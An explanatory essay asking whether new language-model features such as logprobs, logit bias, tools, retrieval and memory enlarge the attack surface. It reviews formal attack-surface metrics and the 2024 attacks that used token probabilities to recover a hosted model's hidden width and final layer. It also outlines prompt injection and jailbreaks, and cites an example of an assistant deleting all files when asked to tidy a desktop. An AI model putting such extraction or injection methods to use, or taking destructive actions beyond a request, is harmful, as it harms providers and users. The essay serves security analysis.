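# Does Every New Model Affordance Enlarge the Attack Surface?

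## What an affordance is, and what the claim says

The attack surface of a computer system is the set of entry points, exit points, channels and stored data through which an attacker can reach it. Security engineers have long advised keeping that set small, because outsiders can abuse any feature open to them. In 2011, Manadhata and Wing published a formal model for measuring it. Researchers now apply the same reasoning to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Providers keep adding features to these models, such as web browsing, access to e-mail and memory of earlier conversations. The claim is that each new feature enlarges the attack surface.

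Most people who use a language model don't have a copy of it. The model runs on the provider's computers, and a customer's program sends it text over the internet through an application programming interface, or API. The provider's software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, defines the input as a conversation, which is a list of messages that each have a role showing whether the message came from OpenAI, the developer, the user, the model or a tool. The program can also send optional settings, such as a limit on the length of the reply.

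An affordance, or "feature" in everyday language, is anything an interface lets someone do with a model. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes affordances, the ways a model can interact with the world, from capabilities, the tasks it can solve, and puts fine-tuning under capabilities. Under the wider definition above, fine-tuning is also an affordance, because customers can fine-tune a hosted model only if the interface lets them.

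The affordances at issue are these:

- Token probabilities: the interface returns the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a token, or logprob.
- Logit bias: the caller raises or lowers the chance of chosen tokens.
- Fine-tuning: a customer trains the provider's model further on the customer's own data.
- System prompts: the provider or developer sets instructions that the model has learned to rank above the user's.
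- Prefilled replies and editable history: the caller writes the start of the model's next reply, or earlier replies that the model never gave.
- Tools and connectors: the model calls a program, or reads from and acts in another service such as e-mail.
- Retrieval: the system fetches documents at the time of a request and places them in the model's context, the text it works from.
- Memory: the system stores information from one session and feeds it into later ones.
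- Restrictive features: the provider or developer adds something whose purpose is to limit the model, such as a filter on its outputs.

### Who holds the affordance

Four parties can hold an affordance: the provider that runs the model, the developer who builds an application on it, the end user of that application, and an outsider whose text the model reads. Under the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI's own rules override the developer's instructions, which override the user's. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates some. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation of the document around five values. OpenAI still sets boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the work, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*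 (2026).

OpenAI trains its models to follow this ranking, but training doesn't guarantee that they will. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec.

Suppose a shop builds a customer-service chatbot with a system prompt that tells the model to discuss orders and never to promise refunds. The system prompt is an affordance for the developer, who uses it to limit what everyone else can do. Now the shop lets the chatbot open web pages, and a customer asks it to compare a kettle with one reviewed on another site. The review enters the model's context, as the system prompt did, but the reviewer has no account with the provider or the shop and has never met the customer.

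A stranger can attack through prompt injection, hiding instructions in material the model reads to make it act against its user or developer. The US standards agency NIST (2025) attributes this weakness to these models taking in data and instructions through the same channel. NIST calls this kind of injection "indirect", to distinguish it from "direct" prompt injection, in which the user tries to override the system prompt. The user is often the victim of an indirect injection, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and writes prompts to get around restrictions on the model's output. For instance, the user may want an answer that the provider trained the model to refuse.

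Some definitions of attack surface include the holder. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for AI agents (models that carry out tasks through tools), defines an attack surface as an interface through which an adversary can influence the agent's behaviour "under a given access assumption". Without that assumption, the question of whether an affordance enlarges the attack surface has no answer. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists adversaries by what they control. One controls a web page or document that the agent may read, and another has taken over a service that the agent trusts, such as a mailbox. Neither has to be a user of the agent. One party can also hold more than one position. A developer may be the only user of an application, and OpenAI notes that the model cannot know whether there is a separate end user.

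The claim concerns attacks that people mount through the interface, not misbehaviour that starts with the model. The 2025 Model Spec gives an example of each under one heading. In one, a user asks the assistant to clean up a desktop and it deletes all the files. In the other, the assistant follows malicious instructions hidden in a website. Only the second falls under the claim, because a person planted the instructions. A model that pursued goals of its own would also fall outside it. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) draws a similar line, setting "pure alignment theory" aside to study the risks that come from memory, tools, control flow and the protocols that connect agents.

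### Three readings of "more attack surface"

People who say that a feature enlarges the attack surface may mean any of three things.

People who say that a new affordance enlarges the attack surface may mean that it adds possible attacks, where a possible attack is any sequence of interactions open to an attacker, whether or not it would succeed. They may mean that it raises the attack success rate, which is either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of test scenarios in which an attack succeeds within a stated number of attempts. Or they may mean that it increases expected harm, which is the probability of each successful attack times its damage, summed over actual use.

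These measures can easily move in different directions. Suppose testers try 100 attacks on a chatbot and 10 work. The developer adds memory, the testers write 100 new attacks that exploit it, and 2 of those work. There are now more possible attacks and more working ones (12 instead of 10), but the success rate has dropped from 10% to 6% because the new scenarios are harder than the old. The counts alone don't determine expected harm. If the ten old attacks produce rude poems and the two new ones expose medical details, harm has probably gone up a lot.

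A little notation shows where the disagreement sits. Let $A$ be the attacks possible before the change and $B$ the ones that the affordance adds. Write $p$ for the probability that an attack happens and succeeds, $d$ for its damage, and $p'$ for the new probability of an old attack once the affordance is in place. If the damage of the old attacks stays the same, expected harm changes by

$$\sum_{b \in B} p_b d_b + \sum_{a \in A} (p'_a - p_a)\, d_a$$

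The left-hand sum is the expected harm from the new attacks, which can't be negative. The right-hand sum is the change in expected harm from the old attacks, and it can be negative if the affordance makes them harder. A filter that blocks many old attacks but introduces one obscure weakness adds to the possible attacks and may still lower expected harm overall.

Some researchers already do more than count interfaces. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026), which studies the AI agent OpenClaw, lists exposed interfaces such as network ports and the endpoints through which new skills arrive. It then gives each one a measured probability that an attacker of stated ability will exploit it, and an estimate of how long the weakness is likely to stay open. An interface that resists every attempt therefore adds almost no risk, even though it increases the count.

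How far the two can differ is visible in *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), which examined open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside tools and data. Weaknesses on the "resource" side made up 29.2% of findings but only 19.1% of expected exposure. Subtracting the published shares from 100% leaves tools with about 10% of findings and about 21% of exposure. By count, then, resources look nearly three times as bad as tools, and by exposure the two are about level. (Exposure in this case is a score that comes from inspecting code without running it. It is a stand-in for harm, since no one was tracking actual damage.)

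A low attack success rate can be misleading, because a useless system is very hard to attack. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026) examined how many attacks on web applications still work when the attacker must go through an AI agent. Changing the interface design while keeping the same agent (Anthropic's Claude Code) shifted the share of surviving attacks by 56.8 percentage points, while changing the agent shifted it by at most 4.5. This is good evidence that the interface matters, at least in the configurations tested. But the narrower designs removed useful operations along with the attacks, and all three designs supported only 42% of the legitimate workflows.

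Within that shared 42%, the designs still differed in which attacks got through. The narrowest kind of interface turns requests into fixed queries. Several attacks on it reached the right operation but lost their harmful part when the system filled in the query's slots. So two interfaces can offer the same useful function but be open to different attacks, and you can't predict the attack surface from a list of features alone.

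Expected harm also depends on who gets hurt. NIST sorts attackers' goals into four categories: disrupting a service, corrupting its results, compromising privacy and enabling misuse. The privacy category includes both the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and users' private data, although those losses fall on different parties. Harm to the provider, users and the public should therefore be considered separately. The provider has secrets to protect, including the weights and the model's design. Users have private data in their conversations and connected accounts. The public has an interest in models not helping people do damage. Developers can lose something too, since a carefully written system prompt may be a trade secret. An affordance that leaks a detail of the model's architecture may matter a good deal to the provider but to no one else.

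### The claim and the case against it

Pelrine and colleagues made an early and relatively careful version of the claim for language models. They tested fine-tuning, function calling and document retrieval soon after OpenAI opened them to developers for GPT-4, and found vulnerabilities in all three. They concluded that any additions to an API's functionality "can create new vulnerabilities", which is weaker than saying that every addition will. Their results are a reason to test the next feature, but they don't prove that it will be vulnerable.

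Later authors state the claim without the "can". Wibowo and Polyzos describe an agent as a set of dual-use components in which "capability expansion directly increases attack surface". They identify a use and an abuse for each component (model, memory, reasoning patterns, tools, guardrails). Dehghantanha and Homayoun write that tools, retrieval and autonomy "vastly" enlarge the surface. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe failures that start in one layer of a system and spread to others, as when a poisoned document leads to a harmful action. The number of routes for such failures can grow faster than the number of features. An agent with four sources of untrusted text and five tools has nine features but twenty routes from a source to a tool.

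The most literal version of the claim concerns agents that extend themselves by acquiring tools. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the growth of an agent's toolset monotonic, meaning that it never shrinks. It also describes a "privilege ratchet", in which excessive initial permissions persist, so the greatest attainable risk can only rise. But the paper's reason is that such agents rarely eliminate capabilities, which is a matter of upkeep. If somebody deleted the unused tools, the toolset would shrink and the greatest attainable risk could fall.

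There is also evidence from restricting affordances. NIST notes that limiting users' access to settings such as logit bias, or returning less detail about token probabilities, can make some attacks less effective, but may also interfere with good uses.

The opposing view is that some affordances give attackers nothing they didn't already have, and that others mainly help defenders, so removing them makes a system smaller but less safe. *Position* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the first argument about one proposed new form of input.

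That second point predates language models. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) warns that reducing the attack surface doesn't necessarily improve security. It gives the example of uninstalling security software, which shrinks the surface by removing interfaces but exposes the machine to whatever the software used to stop. Wibowo and Polyzos give similar examples. They list the system prompt as both a defence and a target, and they recommend retrieval as a check on false statements while warning that attackers can poison the retrieved documents. These examples are consistent with their claim if it is about possible attacks. If it is about expected harm, the examples don't settle whether a new affordance increases or reduces that harm.

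Deeper access for outside evaluators is a harder case, because it both helps defenders and exposes secrets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that log-probabilities, fine-tuning and a view of the model's internal state help evaluators find dangerous abilities that ordinary queries miss. They also acknowledge that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and that an evaluator who can fine-tune the model and inspect its safety filters would learn things that could aid an adversary. They propose keeping the access but controlling who has it, through restricted interfaces, temporary accounts and non-disclosure agreements. A provider would have much more to fear from an anonymous customer than from an evaluator under contract with the same affordance.

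## The theorem behind the claim and the conditions it needs

The phrase "attack surface" entered software security through Microsoft. In *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface*, Howard (2003) advised people to install only the product features they need, so that less code is open to future attack. Howard's reason, given in *Attack Surface*, was that most code eventually fails, however much work goes into its quality.

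Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University then formalized this rule of thumb mathematically. In *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing (2007) defined the attack surface precisely and proved that a larger one allows more attacks, everything else being equal. Manadhata and Wing (2011) restated the result in a book chapter, *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*. This theorem is about as close as anyone has come to proving that every new affordance enlarges the attack surface. But it covers only possible attacks, and it assumes that everything else stays equal, which is true of few product launches.

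### What the model counts

Manadhata and colleagues treat a system as a machine that takes inputs, produces outputs and does some things internally. Around it is an environment made up of a user, a store of data and other systems. The attack surface is a triple, $\langle M, C, I \rangle$:

- $M$ is the set of entry points and exit points, which are the methods (pieces of the program) that receive data from the environment or send data to it.
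- $C$ is the set of channels, such as network sockets, through which outsiders connect.
- $I$ is the set of untrusted data items. These are stored data, such as files and cookies, that both the system and the attacker can reach across separate sessions.

The researchers had file servers and mail servers in mind, but the definitions carry over fairly easily to a hosted chatbot. The code that accepts a prompt is an entry point, and the code that returns the reply is an exit point. The internet connection is a channel. A saved memory is an untrusted data item if an attacker can influence its contents, and so is a document that outsiders can edit and the system later retrieves. Entry points can also be indirect, receiving outside data through another part of the system. If the model turns a user's request into a search query, the code that runs the query is an indirect entry point.

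One attack surface is larger than another if it contains everything in the other plus at least one extra element. In symbols, $M_{\text{new}} \supseteq M_{\text{old}}$, $C_{\text{new}} \supseteq C_{\text{old}}$ and $I_{\text{new}} \supseteq I_{\text{old}}$, and at least one of the three containments is strict.

This definition is so demanding that in many pairs of systems neither surface is larger. If a provider launches a new kind of connector and retires an old one, each surface has something the other lacks. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, compared two mail servers, Courier and Cyrus. Cyrus opened every channel that Courier did, plus one that let users edit their mail filters. But Courier had more entry and exit points (239 to 147), so the definition doesn't rank them.

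The analyst also has to choose what to count as one item. Suppose an interface starts returning token probabilities along with each reply. The analyst could count this as a new exit point or as more data passing through the old one. In the second case the triple is unchanged, and the theorem doesn't apply. The analyst can reasonably count each setting and each returned field separately, and has to do so to get the result that security engineers expect.

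### The theorem and its proof

Write $S_{\text{old}}$ for the system before a launch and $S_{\text{new}}$ for the system afterwards. Theorem 1 is that if $S_{\text{new}}$ has the larger attack surface, then, everything else being equal,

$$\text{attacks}(S_{\text{new}}) \supset \text{attacks}(S_{\text{old}}).$$

Here $\text{attacks}(S)$ is the set of potential attacks on $S$. In this model, a potential attack is any sequence of actions by the system and its environment that includes at least one of the system's inputs or outputs, whether or not anyone intends harm. For example, when a customer asks a shop's chatbot about opening hours, the exchange is a potential attack.

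The proof is short. Take the simplest case, in which the new version has one extra method, $m$.

First, every old interaction is still available, because the launch removed nothing and the rest of the system behaves as before. Each step of an old sequence therefore has a matching step in the new system, so the new set of potential attacks contains the old one.

Second, at least one interaction is new. Because $m$ is an entry or exit point, something in the environment can send data to it or receive data from it. The model assumes that every action can happen in at least one state of the system, so there is at least one sequence in which $m$ runs. That sequence was impossible before, because the old system had no $m$. (If $m$ is an indirect entry point, the sequence first goes through the direct entry point that feeds it.)

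A new channel reduces to the same case because it always brings a new method. In the model, every channel must serve at least one direct entry or exit point, and a method that needs the new channel could not have run in the old system. Manadhata and colleagues say the argument for a new data item is similar.

The proof doesn't rely on vulnerabilities, so it would work just as well for a system with no flaws. "More" potential attacks means that the set after the launch contains all the old sequences of prompts and some others. The set is infinite both before and after the launch, because a chatbot can accept endlessly many sequences of prompts. The theorem can't be used to measure how much worse things have become.

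A second theorem covers the case where the entry points, channels and data items stay the same, but one of them becomes more dangerous or easier to reach. For example, an e-mail connector that could only read messages might now be able to send them through the same method. The new set of potential attacks still contains the old one, but this time the containment isn't strict. In their commentary, the researchers say the number of potential attacks increases, but the formula also allows it to stay the same.

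### From containment to a score

Containment doesn't distinguish between additions as engineers do, so Manadhata and colleagues weight each item by its damage potential divided by the effort needed to access it. A method's damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with, and the effort depends on the access rights an attacker must first obtain.

For instance, in their study of file-transfer servers they gave a damage potential of 5 to methods running as "root", the account with full control of a Unix machine. If anybody can reach such a method without logging in, the effort is 1 and the weight is $5/1 = 5$. If the attacker has to log in first, the effort is 3 and the weight drops to $5/3$, or about 1.7. Writing $w$ for these weights, the score for a system is again a triple:

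$$\left\langle \sum_{m \in M} w(m),\ \sum_{c \in C} w(c),\ \sum_{i \in I} w(i) \right\rangle$$

The researchers compare this to what risk analysts calculate, essentially expected harm. The weight stands in for the damage, and the probability would be the chance that the method, or the method handling the channel or data item, has an exploitable vulnerability. These probabilities are hard to estimate, so the researchers set them all to 1, reasoning that a method with no known flaw may later turn out to have one.

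Assuming that every item is exploitable is a sensible precaution when deciding what to lock down, but a bad assumption for testing whether features are dangerous, because it presupposes the answer. Since every weight is also positive, any addition raises the score. A feature that a hundred specialists tried and failed to break would score the same as a carelessly built one with equal privileges and access rights.

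The researchers write that neither a large attack surface measurement nor a small one shows how many vulnerabilities a system has. The score measures exposure. If a system with a large measurement has vulnerabilities, an attacker will probably need less effort to exploit them and will do more damage.

Manadhata and colleagues also describe a case where their own metric gives a counterintuitive result. One system has 1,000 entry points, each with a weight of 1, and another has a single entry point with a weight of 999. The first scores 1,000 and the second 999, so the first looks slightly less secure, though intuitively it is more secure. They attribute this to extreme events, whose consequences are far greater than those of other events. They don't expect the problem to arise in practice, because they only compare similar systems, such as two versions of the same program.

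That reply may not help much with language models. Letting a chatbot move money adds one entry point to a system that previously only produced text, which is rather like adding the 999.

Using expected harm instead doesn't resolve the puzzle either. Suppose each entry point has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The first system then loses 10 a year on average and the second 9.99, which is practically the same. But if the failures are independent, the first will usually lose close to 10, while the second will lose nothing in most years and 999 in a bad one. Someone who cares mainly about disasters needs to look at the worst cases as well as the average.

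### Conditions that a product launch can break

In the 2011 version, "the rest of the resources" of the two systems must be equal, and the systems share the same environment. The old attacks then keep their old probabilities, so only the harm from new attacks remains in the earlier formula. Under these conditions, expected harm never falls when a provider adds an affordance. A real launch can break these conditions in at least three ways.

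Adding an affordance may change how the model responds to inputs it already accepted, whereas adding a network port to a file server needn't affect how it handles requests on the old ports. A provider may launch the affordance together with a newly trained model. Even if the weights stay the same, the model usually needs a description of any tool it can call, and adding that text to its context can affect replies that have nothing to do with the tool. Some old attacks may therefore stop working, and others may start. The containment in the theorem might technically survive, because the software usually picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so an unlikely reply is still possible. But an attack that works once in a million attempts is very different from one that works half the time, and the set of possible attacks doesn't distinguish between them.

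Defenders may also benefit from a new affordance, but the formal model can't represent this because it includes only one user, "for simplicity", and that user is the attacker. One of the researchers' examples of an exit point is a method that writes to a log file, so under their definition, adding a security log enlarges the attack surface. That is reasonable because logs can leak, but security staff also often rely on logs to discover that an attack has happened.

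Finally, users may give up a riskier practice. Suppose 100 companies let a chatbot work with their e-mail through channel F, which requires them to hand over a password. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Each company has a 2% chance per year of a breach through F, and a breach costs 50. The expected loss across all the companies is

$$100 \times 0.02 \times 50 = 100.$$

The provider now launches channel R, a connector with restricted access. The chance of a breach through R is 0.5% per year, and a breach again costs 50, so R adds an expected loss of 0.25 for each company that uses it. Suppose $m$ companies move wholly to R and the others run both channels. A company that has moved expects to lose 0.25, and a company that runs both expects to lose $1 + 0.25 = 1.25$. The total is

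$$0.25m + 1.25(100 - m) = 125 - m.$$

| Situation | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|
| Before the launch | 100 |
| R added, no company gives up F | 125 |
| R added, 25 companies give up F | 100 |
| R added, 80 companies give up F | 45 |
| R added, all 100 companies give up F | 25 |

The launch does harm if fewer than 25 companies switch and good if more do. In every case, the provider's interface allows more possible attacks than before, because it still offers F and now also offers R. But the theorem doesn't apply to a company that has switched, because the company has lost one channel and gained another, so neither its old surface nor its new one contains the other.

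The launch reduces the total expected loss when the share of companies that switch is greater than $r/f$, where $f$ is the expected loss per company through F and $r$ is the expected loss per company through R. Here the break-even share is $0.25/1$, or a quarter. If R were half as risky as F, more than half of the companies would have to switch. If R were at least as risky as F, the launch would not reduce the total even if every company switched.

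New customers make the sum harder. Suppose the launch attracts another 200 companies that had never connected their e-mail to a chatbot. They add $200 \times 0.25 = 50$ to the expected loss, and now 75 of the original 100 have to give up F just to get back to where things started. A convenient, well-protected feature can therefore increase total harm by being popular, even though it is safer than what it replaces. (Those 200 companies presumably get something useful in return, which the calculation ignores.)

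The effect on expected harm depends on how many customers switch, so you can't work it out by examining the interface alone. None of this shows that substitution is common.

### Early measurements

The first measurements predate the theorem. Howard, Pincus and Wing's *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* scored Windows NT 4.0, Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 on 20 kinds of feature likely to offer opportunities for attack, such as open sockets and guest accounts. Each instance of a feature added a weight to the total. An open socket added 1.0, and a service added 0.4, plus 0.8 if it ran by default and another 0.9 if it ran with administrator privileges.

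Windows Server 2003 had the lowest score. When the researchers switched on IIS, Microsoft's web server, the score rose sharply on NT 4.0 but only marginally on Server 2003. Adding the feature enlarged the measured surface in both cases, as you would expect from the theorem, but the size of the increase depended on how Microsoft had built and configured the rest of the system.

Default settings also mattered. Windows 2000 came with IIS enabled, and many of the users hit by the Code Red and Nimda worms, including one of the paper's three authors, did not know they were running it. Following Microsoft's security checklists, which included disabling services and removing unnecessary accounts, lowered the score from 598.3 to 395.4 on NT 4.0 with IIS, and from 342.2 to 305.1 on Windows 2000. Code Red did not affect machines locked down this way.

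This is suggestive but not a strong test. Howard had drawn up most of the list and set the weights using knowledge of past attacks on Windows, so it isn't very surprising that the scores fit the history of those attacks. Howard and Pincus also worked at Microsoft, where Wing was a visiting researcher, and the company's newest product came out best. The paper cautions that it was too early to draw conclusions about Server 2003.

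Microsoft was less cautious in its marketing. At the launch of Server 2003, chief executive Steve Ballmer said that it had "60 percent less attack surface area by default" than a version of NT 4.0. Coffee (2003), in *Lets Get Below the Surface of IT Measurements*, asked what the target was and what kind of attacks the figure referred to. Howard and colleagues had similar doubts about single totals, which add together things in different units. They thought comparing the number of services two systems run by default was more meaningful than comparing their overall scores. They also pointed out that an owner can make a system as insecure as its predecessor by gradually turning features back on.

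In *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Two FTP Daemons*, Manadhata, Wing and colleagues tried the weighted metric on two file-transfer servers, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, then counted how often each appeared in three public sources of vulnerability reports.

| | ProFTPD | Wu-FTPD |
|---|---|---|
| Score for methods | 312.99 | 392.33 |
| Score for channels | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Score for data | 18.90 | 17.60 |
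| Reports in CERT advisories | 0 | 1 |
| Reports in MITRE's database | 2 | 4 |
| Reports in SecurityFocus's database | 3 | 7 |

(The original paper printed 21.50 for ProFTPD's data score, and the 2007 reports have 18.90, which matches the published counts and weights. The 312.99 also looks like a slip, since the paper's own working gives 321.9. Neither error changes the ranking.)

In *An Attack Surface Metric*, Manadhata and Wing expected a system with a larger attack surface to have more vulnerability bulletins, and they reported that the two servers, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, matched this expectation. Wu-FTPD had more reports in all three sources, but it scored higher only for methods. ProFTPD scored higher for data, so neither server has the larger surface in the theorem's sense. With only two programs, the prediction also had a fair chance of coming true by luck. The three sources probably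 list many of the same flaws, so they aren't three separate tests, and the counts depend partly on how hard people look for them.

The ranking of the two servers also depends on the numbers assigned to privileges and access rights. When Manadhata and colleagues set privilege levels 2 points apart and access levels 17 points apart, Wu-FTPD scored 444.6 for methods and ProFTPD 349.7. With gaps of 17 and 6, the same software ranked in the opposite order, with Wu-FTPD at 1,672.1 and ProFTPD at 1,785.3. The researchers recommend medium gaps for privileges and medium or high ones for access rights, so that both affect the result, but they accept that the exact choice is subjective.

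Weights still seem necessary. Wu-FTPD used 44 files and ProFTPD used 42, so a plain count makes Wu-FTPD's data attack surface slightly larger. But more of Wu-FTPD's files required root access, which is hard for an attacker to get, and its weighted score was lower than ProFTPD's.

The researchers also tested the components of the metric. They surveyed 20 experienced system administrators, and 70% agreed that the ratio of damage to effort indicates how likely attackers are to use something. They also examined 110 Microsoft security bulletins and found that vulnerabilities tended to be rated more severe in methods with higher privileges and less severe in methods that required more access rights. These results support the choice of weights, but they aren't evidence that systems with higher scores suffer more attacks. Manadhata and colleagues acknowledged in 2007 that they had not validated the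 specific measurements.

By 2011, Manadhata and Wing had reported that a majority of vulnerability patches in open-source programs such as Firefox and ProFTPD reduced the attack surface measurement. This provided a little more evidence for the metric. But the remaining patches must have left the measurement unchanged or increased it, even though each removed an exploitable flaw, so security can evidently improve without the attack surface shrinking.

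Perhaps the best early evidence comes from the Sasser worm, which spread through a flaw in a Windows interface for calling procedures remotely. Anyone could use that interface in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Before the worm appeared, Microsoft had restricted the interface to local administrators in Windows Server 2003, without removing it, as part of its effort to reduce the attack surface. The restriction was enough to protect that version from Sasser.

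### Rival definitions

Most people who write about attack surfaces use neither Manadhata and Wing's definition nor any other stated one. *Attack Surface Definitions* (Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 644 papers, articles and reports collected by mid-2016. In 71% of them, the writers used the phrase without defining it or citing a definition. The rest contained 48 definitions. The reviewers sorted the 19 papers whose definitions other writers had cited into six themes.

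Whether the claim is true depends on which definition of attack surface you choose. Some definitions list a system's available features, or its methods, channels and data, so a new affordance enlarges the surface more or less automatically. Others cover only the ways an attacker could actually cause damage, so a feature that offers no feasible attack adds nothing. Others count only the vulnerabilities that users can reach, so a system without vulnerabilities has no attack surface, however many features it has. Definitions based on the flow of data and control through a system count a feature only if it opens a new path. Oddly, some writers use the phrase for the barriers that keep attackers out. In their sense, adding a firewall or an output filter would enlarge the attack surface and make the system safer.

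Theisen and colleagues regard the definition by Howard, Pincus and Wing as standard. But they doubt any single definition would suit every purpose, and they advise writers to choose one that fits their field, cite it and state what kind of system they are applying it to.

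## Token probabilities and logit bias

Logprobs give a developer a rough idea of how close the model came to writing something else. Suppose a program asks a model to label e-mails as "spam" or "safe". The reply "spam" looks the same whether the model gave that token a probability of 99% or 51%, but the logprobs are about −0.01 and −0.67, so the program can send doubtful e-mails to a person for review. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes using logprobs as a lightweight signal of confidence in a label.

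Logit bias lets the developer change the probabilities. The model first computes a raw score, or logit, for each token, and a formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $b_i$ is the bias that the developer sets for it (normally zero), its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i + b_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + b_j}}$$

A logit bias of $b$ on a single token multiplies its odds by $e^b$. For example, a token with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, and a bias of 1 raises its chance to about 23%. According to OpenAI, values like −100 should ban a token, and values like 100 should force the model to choose it. Developers use logit bias to keep replies in a fixed format or to block unwanted words.

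The main secret that token probabilities and logit bias could expose is the model's design. Neither feature lets outsiders slip text into the model's context or lets the model take actions.

### Why probabilities reveal a model's width

A large model may have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, but it computes their scores from a much shorter list of numbers, the hidden state, which it produces from the text. The final layer computes each token's logit as a fixed weighted sum of those numbers. This can be written as $z = Wh$, where $h$ is the hidden state, $W$ is a table of weights with one row per token and $d$ columns, and $d$ is the length of the hidden state, called the model's hidden width. Versions of Meta's open model LLaMA have widths between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000.

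Here is a toy model with a hidden width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens. Its final layer turns the hidden numbers $x$ and $y$ into the scores $x$, $y$, $x + y$ and $x - y$.

| Hidden state | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| (2, 5) | 2 | 5 | 7 | −3 |

Of the four scores, C always equals A plus B, and D equals A minus B. Someone who saw only the scores, for enough different texts, would notice that they vary in just two independent ways and could conclude that the width is 2. The same is true of a real model, with $d$ in place of 2.

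Interfaces return logprobs instead of logits, but that hides very little. With no bias set, the logarithm of the softmax is

$$\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

and the amount subtracted is the same for every token. The gaps between the logits therefore survive.

Providers care about the width because it often correlates with the total parameter count, which many of them keep secret. OpenAI left GPT-4's size and architecture out of its technical report, citing competition and safety.

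### What researchers recovered in 2024

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that this leak could be exploited in practice. They first tested their method on six open models with publicly known widths, and its estimate was exact or off by one for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the method gave 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

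With OpenAI's permission, they then tested five of its commercial models. For under $20, they recovered the entire final layer of two small ones, ada and babbage, which revealed widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also recovered the width of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for about $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the numbers and asked the researchers not to publish them.

They did not recover the rest of any model. They estimated that extracting the final layer of gpt-3.5-turbo would cost between $2,000 and $8,000, depending on the version, but chose not to do so to keep its weights secure. Even for ada and babbage, they recovered the final layer only up to an unknown linear transformation, because many different final layers can produce identical outputs if the earlier layers change to compensate.

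The final layer is also a small part of the model. In the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, it has 8,192 columns and 32,000 rows, or about 262 million weights, which is 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond that layer and no immediate practical consequences of learning it. They left open whether such attacks threaten providers more than distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of theirs.

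The researchers told the affected companies about the weakness before publishing, and they deleted the data they had taken from OpenAI's models. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

The attack depended more on logit bias than on logprobs. Commercial interfaces returned logprobs for only the few most likely tokens, and on such interfaces every version of the attack needed logit bias. Adding logprobs made the attack about ten times cheaper, so one possible defence was to forbid customers from using both features in the same request. OpenAI had similarly stopped customers in 2023 from combining logprobs with a setting that repeated the prompt, while leaving each available on its own.

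Another option was to replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens. This would stop the attack and still let developers block words, but they could no longer make a token slightly more or less likely. Carlini and colleagues also considered adding noise to the logits, which makes the model less useful, and disguising the width. They demonstrated the disguise by altering GPT-2 Small so that it appeared to have a width of 1,024. A provider could hide its own model's width in the same way and keep both features.

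### The same leak as a way to check on providers

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, discovered the weakness independently and drew a different lesson from it. They estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo had a width of about 4,096. Their raw measurement was between 4,600 and 4,650, but designers usually choose powers of two, and faulty outputs would push the measurement up. So OpenAI's request to keep the number quiet did not keep an estimate out of print for long. (The two teams tested different versions of the model, so their numbers need not match.)

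Finlayson and colleagues were more interested in using the leak to hold providers to account. They call the set of all outputs that a model's final layer can produce its "image". Two models with different final layers almost never have the same image, so it can serve as a signature. In the toy model above, C equals A plus B in every output. If a provider's outputs stopped fitting that rule, customers could tell that the final layer had changed.

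They tried this on successive versions of Pythia, a small open model whose developers published copies from many points in its training. An output from one copy fitted the image of that copy and no other, including the copies just before and after it. By watching both the outputs and the image, an auditor can also learn what kind of change a provider has made:

| What the auditor sees | Likely explanation |
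|---|---|
| Same outputs, same image | No update |
| Different outputs, same image | A new hidden prompt, or further training that left the final layer alone |
| A small, structured change in the image | Further training with LoRA, a cheap method that adjusts weights in a restricted way |
| A different image | Further training of the whole model |

They left an efficient test for the LoRA case to future work. The signature could also expose a company that sells access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use, even if the company disguises the model with a hidden prompt. But a company that trained the model slightly further could escape detection, so a mismatch doesn't rule out a violation.

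They conclude that the benefits outweigh the harm to providers. They argue that knowing the width doesn't help a competitor build a better model, and that the full set of probabilities only makes known threats, such as distillation, more efficient. The second argument is a bit hasty, because an attack that becomes a hundred times cheaper is more likely to happen. Their argument about the width is stronger, since Carlini's team couldn't find a practical use for it either.

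Their proposal has another difficulty. The audit requires probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and outsiders needed logit bias to obtain them. When providers restricted logit bias, they obstructed auditors as well as attackers.

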